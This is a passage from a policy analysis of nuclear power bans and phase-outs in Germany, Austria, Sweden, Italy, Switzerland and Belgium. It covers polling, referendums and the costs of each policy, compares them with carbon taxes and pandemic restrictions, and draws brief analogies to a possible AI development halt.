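The foundation doesn't name a poll for "nine out of ten", and named polls from that year gave lower figures. Ipsos' *Die meisten Atomkraftgegner in Deutschland, Italien und Mexiko* (2011) reported that in June 2011 nearly 80% of Germans opposed generating electricity from nuclear power. In the same month, the pollster Infratest dimap found that 54% thought the accelerated exit was right. "Nine out of ten" may come from a question about leaving nuclear power eventually, which people who wanted the reactors to run until 2036 could also support.

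The 2025 survey, run by the market research company Innofact and published by the energy price comparison website Verivox, asked 1,007 people, "Do you support Germany's return to nuclear power?" Statista's *Befürworten Sie den Wiedereinstieg von Deutschland in die Atomkraft?* (2025) gives the original wording and the answers, which were 55% yes, 36% no and 9% undecided. Respondents differed on what a return should involve. Shelton's *German poll* (2025) reports that only 22% wanted just the most recently closed reactors back, while 32% wanted Germany to build new ones.

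Polls that asked whether the exit was right are easier to compare. Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023) reports both Infratest dimap results, and Statista (2023) gives the wording of the later question. The other results come from the polling institute IfD Allensbach (2021) and from SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026), a survey conducted with YouGov.

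| Date and pollster | What people judged | Share who called it right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011, Infratest dimap | The exit, brought forward to 2022 | 54% |
| 2021, Allensbach | The decision to leave by 2022 and rely mainly on renewables | 56% |
| April 2023, Infratest dimap | "The fact that Germany is phasing out nuclear power" | About 33% |
| March 2026, YouGov | The closure of the last plants and the end of nuclear power production | 40% |

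Approval of the exit in Infratest dimap's polls fell by about 20 points between 2011 and 2023, a serious loss but far smaller than a drop from 90% to 36%. Actual support for an exit may have fallen slightly more, because some people in 2011 may have rejected the 2022 date as too late.

Another comparison, by the Hungarian institute Századvég, shows a bigger change. Asked how much of the country's energy should come from nuclear plants, 66% of Germans answered "not at all" in 2016, and 26% did in 2025. The 2016 figure comes from the European Social Survey, while Századvég did the 2025 survey for the Hungarian government, which supports nuclear power, so a difference in method may explain part of the drop. Anyone who moved from "not at all" to "a little" also contributes to the drop, but could still have been content to see old reactors close.

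### Why opinion turned

Fading memories of nuclear accidents seem a poor explanation for the fall in support for the exit. They should have eroded support slowly, but approval was as high in 2021 as in 2011, although Allensbach's mention of renewables probably raised its figure. Support should also have fallen fastest among people too young to remember Chernobyl, but in the SINUS-Institut survey, 60% of people aged 70 or older called the exit wrong, compared with 38% of those under 30. Of the respondents who had heard of Chernobyl, 53% said it had not changed their view of nuclear power.

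By then, public attention had faded, as Downs would have expected. In a 2018 Allensbach survey published by KernD (2022), the nuclear industry's association, many people felt that the subject had lost much of its relevance once the exit was decided. This loss of attention left approval broad but probably shallow, so a shock could shift it quickly.

The energy crisis of 2022 fits the timing much better. A majority approved of the exit in 2021, a majority wanted to suspend it soon after the invasion, and by August hardly anyone wanted to finish it on schedule. Concern about supply later eased, but approval did not recover. Infratest dimap's *ARD-DeutschlandTrend April 2023* (2023) found that 43% of voters were satisfied with the government's efforts to secure energy supplies in early April 2023, 16 points more than the previous October. Yet almost 60% still opposed the exit that month. Energy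 prices can explain why opinion turned against the exit, but they can't by themselves explain why most people remained opposed.

There is less evidence that the second price shock, which followed the war on Iran in 2026, turned more people against the exit. The Bertelsmann Foundation blames both crises, but the survey it cites dates from March 2025, before the war. YouGov polled in mid-March 2026, after the war began, and found slightly more approval of the exit than Infratest dimap had in 2023. But YouGov worded the question differently, and the full price increase may not have reached household bills by then.

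Climate concern had made some people more open to nuclear power before the crisis. In a May 2021 Civey poll, 50.1% of Germans wanted to use it to meet the EU's climate targets and 42.8% did not, according to Nuklearia (2021), a group that campaigns for nuclear power. That same year, 56% told Allensbach that leaving nuclear power was right. Some people apparently supported nuclear power when the question mentioned emissions and the exit when it mentioned renewables. In 2026, 44% favored nuclear power for the sake of the climate, 52% for a secure supply and 50% for cheaper electricity. Climate therefore seems to have been a secondary reason, and the party whose voters care most about it still supports the exit.

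Generational change is the least convincing explanation for the shift in opinion. Only around 2% of the electorate changes each year through deaths and eighteenth birthdays, which is far too slow to explain the swing of 2022. Approval of the exit in April 2023 was also highest among people aged 18 to 34, at 50%, so a younger electorate should have increased support for it. Civey's 2021 poll did find support for nuclear power highest among people under 30, at 58.2%, but it asked specifically about the climate.

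Party politics may help explain why approval didn't recover. All the parties had backed the exit in 2011, but by 2022 the conservatives, the Free Democrats and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) all wanted the reactors to run longer. In 2026, 90% of AfD voters and 63% of conservatives thought the exit was wrong, while 62% of Social Democrats and 80% of Greens thought it was right. As in Canada, a shock raised the cost of a policy, and parties then gave people a lasting reason to oppose it. The polls can't separate these two effects.

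### What the exit cost, and the case for it

The 2023 closures had a fairly small effect on electricity prices. The Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH) estimated in 2024 that wholesale electricity would have been 1% to 8% cheaper between mid-April and December 2023 if the last three reactors had kept running, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Habecks Ex-Staatssekretär räumt ein*. That is about €1 to €7 per megawatt-hour. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year would have saved €3.50 to €24.50 annually, before tax, if its supplier had passed on the whole difference. The institute did not subtract the cost of fuel, maintenance and safety work, so its estimate does not measure the country's overall loss.

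The earlier closures were more costly, mainly because of air pollution. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that was the value placed on lives lost to pollution. An earlier version of their study estimated about 1,100 such deaths a year. The people who died could not have known that the exit contributed, so this large cost was not visible.

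The anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt, however, argues that the exit pushed governments to expand renewables, which then replaced all of the nuclear electricity and cut coal power by 38%. The group is comparing Germany with its own past, whereas the economists compared it with what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors.

Suppose renewables grow by 90 units while nuclear output falls by 50. Coal output can then fall by 40. If the reactors had stayed open and renewables had grown by the same amount, coal could have fallen by 90. The exit reduced coal use only if renewables would have grown by less than 40 units without it. It probably did encourage some investment in wind and solar power, but in this example it would have had to cause more than half of their growth, which is a lot to attribute to one policy.

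The main argument for the exit was always the risk of an accident. Patrick Graichen, a senior official in the economy ministry when the last reactors closed, conceded in November 2026 that keeping them would have provided more electricity at fairly low running costs. But he refused to call the exit a mistake, because he thinks the risk of an accident matters more. According to Berliner Zeitung, he also called new reactors "sinfully expensive".

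Whether he is right depends on how likely and how bad an accident would be. If closing a group of reactors costs €5 billion a year and a severe accident would do €500 billion of damage, closing them pays off only if the chance of an accident is above 1% a year. The world has had two accidents of the worst category in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which suggests a chance of about 0.08% a year for eight reactors. Jarvis and his co-authors similarly concluded that the exit makes sense only to someone who greatly overestimates the risk. Defenders of the exit can reply that money is a poor measure of the harm done by making part of a crowded country uninhabitable, and that two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate.

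They also point to nuclear waste, for which Germany still has no permanent storage site, and to the cost to taxpayers. Carsten Schneider, the Social Democratic environment minister, argues that a risky technology that still needs subsidies after 75 years has had its chance. Waste is a better argument against building new reactors than for closing working ones, since Germany must store decades of it either way. Still, 54% of respondents in the SINUS-Institut survey said the unsolved waste problem frightened them, while only 22% were seriously worried about an accident in Europe.

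### Why the exit outlasted its support

A restriction can last because people support it, or because reversing it would take more money and time than its opponents think it is worth. Germany's nuclear exit depended first on public support and later on the difficulty of reversing it. In 2010 most Germans supported the exit, but Parliament could loosen it by changing an annex to the law. By 2026 most thought the exit had been a mistake, but reversing it would take billions of euros and several years.

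Each closure contributed to this by making the exit harder to reverse and leaving fewer reactors to save. By 2022 only three of the 17 reactors were still running, and they produced a small share of Germany's electricity, which is why the IWH estimated such a modest effect on prices. Stopping the exit by then offered little benefit, even to people who regretted the whole policy.

Physical obstacles don't explain the last closures, however, since the three reactors were still working. The law required them to close unless Parliament changed it, and the Greens, who were in government, had strong reason to block a longer extension because their party grew out of opposition to nuclear power. In *Gemeinsam gewonnen*, Simon (2023) credits the wider anti-nuclear movement with winning a 50-year struggle. The Greens and this movement gave the phase-out the organized defenders that Canada's carbon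 rebate lacked.

Two weeks after the closures, the Bundestag rejected an AfD bill against the exit by 551 votes to 64 (Bundestag (2023)). The parties other than the AfD and the conservatives held fewer than 500 seats, so many conservatives must have voted against the bill even though their party had criticized the closures. Mainstream parties' refusal to work with the AfD has protected the exit ever since.

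Merz's position shows how these obstacles combine. He has called the exit a "serious strategic mistake" but irreversible, according to Pinsent Masons' *German and French investors revisit nuclear opportunities as energy realities shift*. In March 2026 he said again that he regretted it but could not roll it back. His conservatives have 208 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, and their coalition partner, the Social Democrats, rejects a return. DW reports that he would need the AfD's votes for a majority, but he has ruled out working with the party.

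A further obstacle is that the plants' owners have been dismantling them. Estimates of what a restart would cost differ widely. Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a public bank, put the cost of reviving six reactors at €21 billion to €42 billion, with a middle estimate of €30 billion, or €5 billion each. The consultancy Radiant Energy Group estimated that five could run again within about four years for €8.5 billion, or €1.7 billion each, according to a supporter of nuclear power interviewed in Junge Freiheit's *Jetzt räumt sogar Habecks Staatssekretär Vorteile der Kernkraft ein*. In June 2026 former plant managers, who would not have to finance a restart, wrote to the government that it was "a technically feasible and sensible option" (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)).

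The companies that might finance a return to nuclear power are unwilling. Markus Krebber, the head of RWE, Germany's largest electricity producer, says a private company cannot invest even in small new reactors, because no supplier will commit to a fixed price and building time. A later government might also close a reactor early. If a restart cost €5 billion and would earn back €8 billion over 20 years, but nothing if the reactor were closed first, then to break even a company would need to be at least 63% sure that the reactor would survive about five more elections. Few managers would be that sure, because German governments extended the reactors' lives in 2010, cut them short in 2011 and later agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

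Not everyone who regrets the exit wants to reverse it. In the 2026 survey, 53% called it wrong, but only 39% included nuclear power when asked which energy sources Germany should use in the future, compared with 62% for solar and 60% for wind. A similar gap existed in August 2022, when 67% wanted to keep the existing reactors for another five years but 52% opposed building new ones, according to Engineering News' *Polls show German public support for operating nuclear reactors for longer*. People may reasonably think that it was wasteful to close working plants and that it would also be wasteful to pay for new ones.

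This kind of irreversibility protects a phase-out much better than a moratorium. Governments can lift a moratorium as soon as opinion changes, although investors may still hesitate. An AI halt would gain similar protection only if countries dismantled something expensive, such as advanced chip factories. That would also make the halt a harsher policy, because its supporters could not easily correct the mistake if they turned out to be wrong.

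The German debate has continued through 2026. In April Jens Spahn, who leads the conservatives in the Bundestag, said he was open to discussing a restart, while Merz did not expect it to lower energy prices quickly (Rhein-Zeitung's *Kernkraft* (2026)). By October, 88% of people in another poll wanted the country to depend less on imported energy (Rhein-Zeitung's *Umfrage* (2026)), and in late November experts called for a new energy policy that includes nuclear power (Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026)). But when gas prices rose in August, Sepp Müller, one of Spahn's deputies, proposed running the coal plants Germany still had around the clock until new gas plants were ready (Rhein-Zeitung's *Energie* (2026)).

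## Nuclear bans decided by referendum: Austria, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland

Germans never voted directly on the nuclear exit. Austria, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland did hold referendums on nuclear power, and the Swiss have voted on it often enough that their results form a rough time series. Unlike polls, referendums show what people choose when the choice has consequences. But the results depend heavily on the wording of the question and leave out people who didn't vote.

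| Vote | What voters decided | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Whether to start up a finished reactor | 50.5% no | Parliament banned nuclear power, and the ban still holds |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three phase-out plans to adopt | 58% for the two slower plans, 38.7% for closure within ten years | Parliament set 2010 as the end date, then dropped it; six reactors run and the government wants more |
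| Italy, November 1987 | Whether to strike out three provisions that supported nuclear power | 72% to 81% yes | Governments closed the industry by 1990 |
| Italy, June 2011 | Whether to strike out rules that allowed a new nuclear program | 94% yes | The program ended; in 2026 Parliament passed a law to prepare a return |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | A ten-year moratorium on new plants | 54.5% yes | No permits until 2000 |
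| Switzerland, September 1990 | A phase-out of existing plants | 47.1% yes | The plants kept running |
| Switzerland, May 2003 | Another ten-year moratorium | 41.6% yes | New plants stayed legal |
| Switzerland, May 2003 | A phase-out of existing plants | 33.7% yes | The plants kept running |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Closure of each reactor after 45 years | 45.8% yes | Reactors may run as long as they are safe |
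| Switzerland, May 2017 | An energy law that banned new plants | 58.2% yes | The ban took effect in 2018; voters decide in February 2027 whether to lift it |

### Austria's idle power station

Austria finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, before it voted on whether to use it. On 5 November 1978 the opponents won by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Some of those votes had little to do with reactors, because Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who were happy with nuclear power a reason to vote against it. Kreisky stayed on, and six months later his party won the highest share of the vote in its history.

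Parliament banned nuclear power that December, but for several years the ban looked fragile. In 1980 about 421,000 Austrians signed a petition to open the plant, almost three times as many as signed a rival petition to keep it closed. An attempt to reopen the question in Parliament failed in March 1985, and the owners stopped paying to keep the plant ready. A year later, rain brought fallout from Chernobyl down on Austria. The ban has had constitutional status since 1999. In 2016, 78% of Austrians with an opinion wanted none of their country's energy to come from nuclear plants, according to figures published by the Hungarian institute Századvég.

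Chernobyl can't fully explain how a near tie became 78%. Fallout was also heavy in Sweden, which kept its reactors. Swedes would have had to give up over 40% of their electricity, whereas Austrians only had to forgo electricity they had never received from Zwentendorf. Other plants supplied that electricity instead. Hydropower provides about 60% of Austria's power, and a coal-fired station was built a few kilometers from Zwentendorf. The coal smoke was harmful, but few people would have blamed the ban for it.

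The visible cost was the plant, at more than 5 billion schillings. Austrians had already spent that money when they voted, and the case for rescuing the investment weakened as the equipment aged. The parties also stopped fighting over the issue. Kreisky's party had wanted the plant but accepted the result, and later governments of both left and right campaigned against reactors across the border, such as the Czech plant at Temelín, which Austrian voters could oppose without giving anything up. This fits the policy feedback account, in which a restriction is most at risk in its early years.

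### Sweden's date that passed

Sweden voted a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three options on the ballot promised a phase-out, so nobody could vote to keep nuclear power for good. Under the two slower plans, the country would first bring up to 12 reactors into use and then close them as its need for electricity allowed. Only six were running at the time, so the vote for a phase-out also approved doubling the number of reactors.

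Sweden's parliament chose 2010 as the end date for nuclear power, and the country's twelfth reactor started up in 1985. The government dropped the deadline in 1997, before any large reactor had closed. Two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, shut down in 1999 and 2005. Ten were still running in 2010, and that June parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Four more closed between 2016 and 2020, mainly because they were losing money.

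Because the deadline was 30 years away, the politicians who set it did not have to act. Their successors would have had to close working plants, and the plan included no earlier steps that would have forced anyone to start. The slower plans had also made closure depend on the need for electricity, which gave every later government a respectable reason to wait.

Since 2024, Swedish law has no longer limited the country to ten reactors at existing sites, and the government offers loans for new reactors. *Which EU countries could reverse their nuclear energy phaseouts?* by Dell'Anna and Zaba lists Sweden among the countries considering small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build in factories and deliver to the site.

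### Italy votes twice after accidents

Italy held its referendum in 1987, 18 months after Chernobyl. Italians voted on how the state chose sites for plants, on payments to local councils, and on whether Enel, the national electricity company, could take part in nuclear projects abroad. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* points out that none of these measures required a reactor to be switched off, though the political meaning of the vote was clear and governments acted on it.

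Italians gave up very little electricity. According to L'Unione Sarda's *La nuova vita del nucleare dopo quarant’anni di esilio*, when they voted, one of the country's four plants had been idle since 1978 and two more since the autumn of 1986. The fourth stopped in 1987. As in Austria, rejecting nuclear power mostly meant giving up future electricity.

In 2009, Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to bring back nuclear power. Grandi (2026), an opponent of nuclear power, recalls in *Nucleare* that people claimed at the time that public opinion had changed and that a referendum against the law would fail. The Fukushima accident happened three months before the vote in June 2011. The government suspended its program but kept the option of resuming it, and 94% of those who cast a valid vote chose to repeal the rules.

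The 94% exaggerates how united Italians were. Such a referendum counts only if more than half the electorate votes, so supporters of nuclear power could help their side more by staying home than by voting. Turnout was 54.8%, so roughly half of all eligible voters voted against the program. That is a minimum for opposition, since some opponents surely stayed home too. The same ballot covered water privatization and a law that helped Berlusconi avoid trial, which probably raised turnout.

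Italy's parliament has now tried again, with a law that requires the government to write new nuclear rules within 12 months. The Senate gave it final approval on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law doesn't authorize any plant or choose any site (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni defended it as protection against international crises and dependence on other countries. Under the national energy plan, nuclear plants would start producing power around 2035 and meet between 11% and 22% of electricity demand by 2050 (Teleborsa, *Nucleare, il Senato approva in via definitiva il ddl delega*, 2026).

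Italian law gives referendum results limited and temporary protection against Parliament. Voters can repeal a law but can't enact a permanent ban. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2012, in a case about local public services, that Parliament may not simply restore what voters have repealed, and Giornale di Brescia describes this as a general principle. Parliament may still pass a different law on the same subject. Grandi argues that the new law isn't different enough, because it again concerns nuclear fission, and that nothing shows voters have changed their minds. He wants a third referendum. If there is one, the events of 2011 suggest that neither side should rely on polls taken before an accident.

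### Switzerland's ten-year pause

The Swiss moratorium of 1990 is the closest precedent for a pause with a fixed end. It stopped the government from licensing new nuclear plants for ten years but did not affect the five existing reactors. Voters rejected a phase-out on the same day, and in 2003 they voted on both options again. These paired votes are unusually informative because the same people answered both questions after seeing the same news.

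| Share voting yes | Moratorium on new plants | Phase-out of existing plants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 54.5% | 47.1% | 7.4 points |
| 2003 | 41.6% | 33.7% | 7.9 points |
| Change | −12.9 points | −13.4 points | |

In both years the moratorium did seven or eight points better than the phase-out, as we would expect if people mind losing a working power station more than missing a new one. In 1990 that gap was enough for the moratorium to pass while the phase-out failed. A simple pause might have had a larger advantage in 2003, because that year's moratorium proposal also required a vote before any reactor could run for more than 40 years, which probably put off some people who only wanted a pause.

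Support for both policies fell by about 13 points between the two votes, although the pause had cost the Swiss almost nothing because no company was about to build a reactor. Protesters had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, in 1975, and its backers had given up in 1988. A better explanation is the time that had passed since the Chernobyl accident, which was four years old at the first vote and 17 years old at the second. A long economic slump in the 1990s may also have made people more receptive to warnings about electricity costs.

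Stockholm's drivers came to like their congestion charge after living with it and seeing shorter queues. Ten years of Switzerland's moratorium on new reactors had no such effect on voters, because it brought no benefit they could see. A cautious voter in 2003 could reasonably conclude either that the pause had kept the country safe or that it had made no difference.

The expiry date also meant that supporters needed a new majority to renew the moratorium, whereas opponents would have needed one to repeal a permanent ban. To renew it through a constitutional initiative, supporters had to win a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters. The moratorium lasted its full term and lapsed in September 2000 without being repealed. Voters did not decide on a second one until more than two years later.

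The dispute behind the pause was also still unsettled when the decade ended. Voters in the canton of Nidwalden blocked a proposed store for radioactive waste in 1995 and again in 2002, so the country was no closer to knowing what to do with its waste. An AI halt that lasts until emulation works would avoid this problem because it would end on a condition instead of a date. But it could not promise a definite end, and that promise may have won over cautious voters in 1990.

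After the moratorium, Swiss power companies waited until 2008 to apply for permission to build three new reactors. The Fukushima accident ended those plans, and the government decided not to replace existing reactors when they closed. As in 1990, voters were willing to block new reactors but not to close existing ones early. In 2014, 63% in the canton of Bern rejected an early end for the Mühleberg reactor (World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Switzerland*), and in 2016 voters nationwide refused to set closing dates. In 2017, 58.2% accepted the law that banned new plants. That law also funded renewable energy, so some people may have voted for it despite the ban. Mühleberg's owner closed the reactor in 2019 anyway because upgrades would have cost too much.

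### The Swiss vote of February 2027

In 2024 right-wing and business groups launched an initiative called "Stop the Blackout" to lift the ban. In response, the government proposed lifting it by changing an ordinary law instead of the constitution. The proposal barely passed. The lower house first sent it back by 100 votes to 97, asking for information on the financial consequences (Bluewin's *National Council wants no new nuclear power plants for now*), then approved it days later, on 18 June 2026.

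Opponents of the change in the law collected 78,922 valid signatures, more than the 50,000 needed to force a referendum (Corriere del Ticino, *Legge federale sull’energia nucleare, referendum riuscito*, 2026). The vote is on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo, *Swiss to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*). The initiative's backers have conditionally withdrawn it, so only the change in the law is on the ballot.

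The yes campaign focuses mostly on winter, when Swiss hydropower produces less and people need more electricity. The centre-right FDP says the country already has to import up to 12% of its needs (cash.ch's *FDP lanciert Ja-Kampagne zum Kernenergiegesetz*). The no campaign objects to the cost, the risk of accidents and the waste. It says a new plant would cost up to 43 billion francs (cash.ch's *Referendum gegen neue AKWs in der Schweiz eingereicht*) and fears that taxpayers and customers would pay. One member of the Centre party told Parliament that a state-guaranteed price for nuclear electricity would crowd out hydropower, even though the law is meant to secure supply.

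Polls suggest a close result. A gfs.bern survey in March and April 2026, paid for by the association of Swiss electricity companies, found 50% for lifting the ban and 44% against, with a sampling error of about three points. In the same survey, 59% thought building new-generation plants made sense (SRF's *Atomkraft* (2026)), so some people who see sense in new plants evidently don't support lifting the ban. The association's survey a year earlier found 56% in favor of new plants, which Le News reported as the first majority since the phase-out decision.

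That claim was too strong. In September 2024 the Leewas institute found 53% in favor of new plants, two weeks after finding 51% against (World Nuclear News' *Poll finds majority of Swiss support nuclear new build*). Public opinion rarely changes that quickly, and these were online surveys, so the swing probably has as much to do with who responded as with any real shift. A February 2022 poll for the Swiss Nuclear Forum, an industry group, had already found a majority for lifting the ban, and more than 96% of its interviews took place before Russia invaded Ukraine (World Nuclear News' *Majority of Swiss support nuclear new build*).

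### Belgium repeals its phase-out without a referendum

Belgium's Parliament passed a phase-out law in 2003 that banned new reactors and required existing ones to close after 40 years. Later governments postponed several closures, and after the invasion of Ukraine agreed to keep two reactors running until 2035. On 15 May 2025, Parliament removed the phase-out and the ban on new reactors from the law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The vote count comes from *Phasing out nuclear power* (de Rougemont and Debiez, 2026), an article by opponents of nuclear power, who had no reason to exaggerate the support for repeal.

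Two more reactors still closed that autumn. Their owner, Engie, had planned for closure and refused to keep them running, and it prefers to invest in wind, solar, batteries and gas. Belgian reactors therefore closed even after the government had abolished their official closing date, whereas Swedish reactors kept running past theirs.

A referendum seems to make a nuclear ban politically harder to reverse, but it doesn't prevent reversal. Repeal was simpler in Belgium, where voters had never approved the ban, than in Italy, where opponents can argue that Parliament is overruling the people. But Sweden abandoned its phase-out even though it had held a referendum, while Germany completed its own without asking voters directly.

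### What polls across Europe show

Opposition to nuclear power has fallen across the European Union since 2016, including in countries that banned it, according to Századvég. The recent figures come from a telephone survey of 30,000 people in 30 countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 for the Hungarian government, which is building new reactors.

| Share of people with an opinion who want no nuclear energy | 2016 | 2025–26 |
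|---|---|---|
| European Union | 45% | 15% |
| Austria | 78% | 43% |

As with the German figures from this series, the 2016 data come from a different survey. That survey did not cover every EU country that year, so part of the change may be due to method. Supporters of nuclear power rose from 17% to 37%, but the largest group, nearly half, is still those Századvég calls "acceptors", who want only a little of it.

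The EU's 2024 Eurobarometer, a survey with a different sponsor, also found the public favorable, though less strongly. In it, 56% expected nuclear energy to have a positive effect on their way of life over the next 20 years, and 35% expected a negative one. The positive share had risen since 2021 in 24 of the 35 countries surveyed, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*.

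Austrian opinion took longer to soften. In Századvég's survey of late 2022, at the height of the energy crisis, Austria was one of only two countries where a majority still wanted no nuclear power. Three years later, this was no longer the majority view. The ban has not come under serious threat, making it another case of a policy surviving a decline in public support.

### Do plentiful alternatives explain which bans last?

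One explanation for these histories is that a ban lasts when it only requires people to forgo benefits and other energy is plentiful, and weakens when energy becomes scarce. Austria is the usual example because its rivers provide plentiful hydropower. The hydropower shares below are approximate, except for the Swiss share, which is the 2025 figure from News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026).

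| Country | Hydropower's share of electricity | Reactors running | State of the ban or phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 60% | 0 | In force, in the constitution |
| Switzerland | 55.5% | 4 | In force, vote due in February 2027 |
| Sweden | 40% | 6 | Abandoned |
| Italy | 15% to 20% | 0 | Parliament preparing a return |
| Belgium | Under 1% | 2 | Repealed |

Surveys support the part about scarcity. Brugidou and Bouillet (2023), in *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion?*, found that support for nuclear power rose between 2021 and 2022 by 18 points in Italy, 15 in Germany and 12 in Belgium. Support for coal grew even faster in relative terms, by 39% on average across the countries they studied, compared with 28% for nuclear power and 18% for gas. People had hardly discovered new virtues in coal. They wanted more electricity from anywhere. (Brugidou works for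 the research arm of EDF, the company that runs France's reactors, but the finding about coal does his employer no favors.)

Those respondents were still worried, too. In 2022 between 60% and 70% of people in France, Germany and Britain thought an underground store for nuclear waste would be dangerous for those living nearby. More of them chose nuclear power anyway, because the danger mattered less to them when weighed against their electricity bills.

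An experiment in six countries, including Italy, supports the same conclusion. For *Towards Nuclear Fusion?*, Butorac, Lalli and Nicoli (2026) showed people pairs of hypothetical nuclear projects that differed in features such as distance from homes, fuel origin and electricity price. The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate each one's effect on support. The price to consumers had the largest effect, and emissions had a much smaller one. The experiment can't show that a new plant would lower bills, and recent European reactors have gone far over budget.

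Scarcity doesn't fully explain the timing, however. Századvég says opposition began to fall before the energy crisis, and Brugidou and Bouillet trace part of the French shift to elections in 2021, when some candidates campaigned against wind farms. The Swiss poll of February 2022 also came too early for the war to explain it. Memories of accidents were fading, and countries that planned to switch to electric heating and cars needed more low-carbon power.

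The part about hydropower is less convincing. Austria and Switzerland get a similar share of their electricity from hydropower, and both tend to import power in winter, but only the Swiss are about to vote on lifting their ban. Plentiful hydropower also didn't stop Austrian opposition to nuclear power from falling by 35 points, compared with 30 in the EU as a whole, though from a much higher starting level.

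A clearer difference between the two countries is that Switzerland has operating reactors and Austria has none. Switzerland's four remaining reactors are old, and they supplied 27.2% of its electricity in 2025. While they run, a ban on replacing them takes nothing away from people. Once they start to close, the same ban will look like the cause of a gap in supply. A moratorium on machines that wear out gradually becomes a phase-out, and voters can foresee this.

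Italy is harder to explain. It had no reactors left to close after 1990, but it also had little hydropower by Austrian standards and some of Europe's most expensive electricity. It has still gone 36 years without generating nuclear power, helped by imports that include electricity from French reactors. Both attempts to bring nuclear power back followed jumps in energy prices, in 2008 and 2022, so scarcity seems to explain when politicians tried. The first attempt failed because of the Fukushima accident in Japan.

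Energy scarcity turned opinion against nuclear bans nearly everywhere, but it changed policy most readily in countries with working reactors whose lives they could extend or which they would soon need to replace. Austria had no working reactors, but it also had party agreement and a constitutional ban, and five countries are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

Lifting a ban is also a much smaller step than building a plant, which may be why parliaments have become willing to do it. Swiss opponents of new reactors argue that none might be ready before 2050, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants*, and the FDP assures voters that they could still make the final decision on any particular project. Switzerland could therefore vote to end its ban in February and still have no new reactor for another quarter of a century.

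## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares 17 restrictions. Some entries are judgments, such as counting a fuel charge as a loss because people pay more for something they already buy. "Reversal" means a government repealed the restriction, gave up its schedule or passed a law to undo it, even if a later government changed course. Temporary relief, such as Sweden's pause in fuel tax increases, doesn't count. Shocks made a restriction harder to bear unless the table marks them "helped".

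| Restriction and start | Who paid | Visible cost? | Loss or forgone benefit | Endpoint | Benefit seen along the way | Outside shock | Obstacles to repeal | Years until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, lockdowns, 2020 | Everyone | Yes | Loss | None at first | Falling cases | New variants | Few | Each lifted within months |
| New Zealand, elimination of COVID-19, 2020 | Everyone | Yes | Loss | Vaccination | Long spells of normal life | Delta variant | Few | Phased out after 1.5 |
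| China, zero-COVID, 2020 | Everyone | Yes | Loss | None | Normal life until Omicron | Omicron variant | No free elections | Almost 3 |
| Australia, carbon price, 2012 | Large emitters, then households | Yes, in power bills | Loss | None | Little | None | Few | 2 |
| Canada, consumer carbon charge, 2019 | Fuel users | Yes | Loss | None | Rebate, often unnoticed | Inflation | Few | 6 |
| British Columbia, carbon tax, 2008 | Fuel users | Yes | Loss | None | Cuts in other taxes | Inflation | Party agreement until 2024 | Almost 17 |
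| Washington State, carbon market, 2023 | Fuel suppliers, then drivers | Yes | Loss | None | Buses, ferries, free youth travel | High living costs | Services at risk | None yet |
| France, rising fuel carbon tax, 2014 | Fuel users | Yes, by 2018 | Loss | None | Little | Oil price rebound | Few | Almost 5 |
| Sweden, carbon tax, 1991 | Mostly households | Yes, when oil is dear | Loss | None | Cuts in other taxes | Oil prices in 2022 | Party agreement, need for revenue | None in 35 |
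| Stockholm, congestion charge, 2006 | Drivers | Yes, at each crossing | Loss | For the trial only | Shorter queues within days | None | Referendum, then party agreement | None since 2007 |
| Germany, nuclear exit, 2002 | Power companies and customers | Little before 2022 | Loss | None | Little | Fukushima (helped), gas crisis | Dismantled plants, coalition politics | 8, then restored and completed |
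| Austria, nuclear ban, 1978 | Owners of the idle plant | Only the plant | Forgone | None | Little | Chernobyl (helped), gas crisis | Constitution, party agreement | None in 48 |
| Sweden, nuclear phase-out, 1980 | Electricity customers | Little | Loss, mostly never imposed | None | Little | Chernobyl (helped) | Referendum | 17 |
| Italy, nuclear exit, 1987 | Electricity customers | Little | Mostly forgone | None | Little | Fukushima (helped), energy prices | Referendums | 22, then blocked; second attempt under way |
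| Switzerland, nuclear moratorium, 1990 | Almost nobody | No | Forgone | Ten years | Little | None | Few needed | Expired after 10 |
| Switzerland, ban on new reactors, 2018 | Almost nobody yet | No | Forgone | None | Little | Gas crisis | Referendum | None yet; vote in February 2027 |
| Belgium, nuclear phase-out, 2003 | Power companies and customers | Little before 2022 | Loss | None | Little | Gas crisis | Few | 22, after earlier delays |

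The closing dates in the German, Swedish and Belgian nuclear laws mark when the restrictions take full effect, not when they end, so they don't count as endpoints.

### Visible cost

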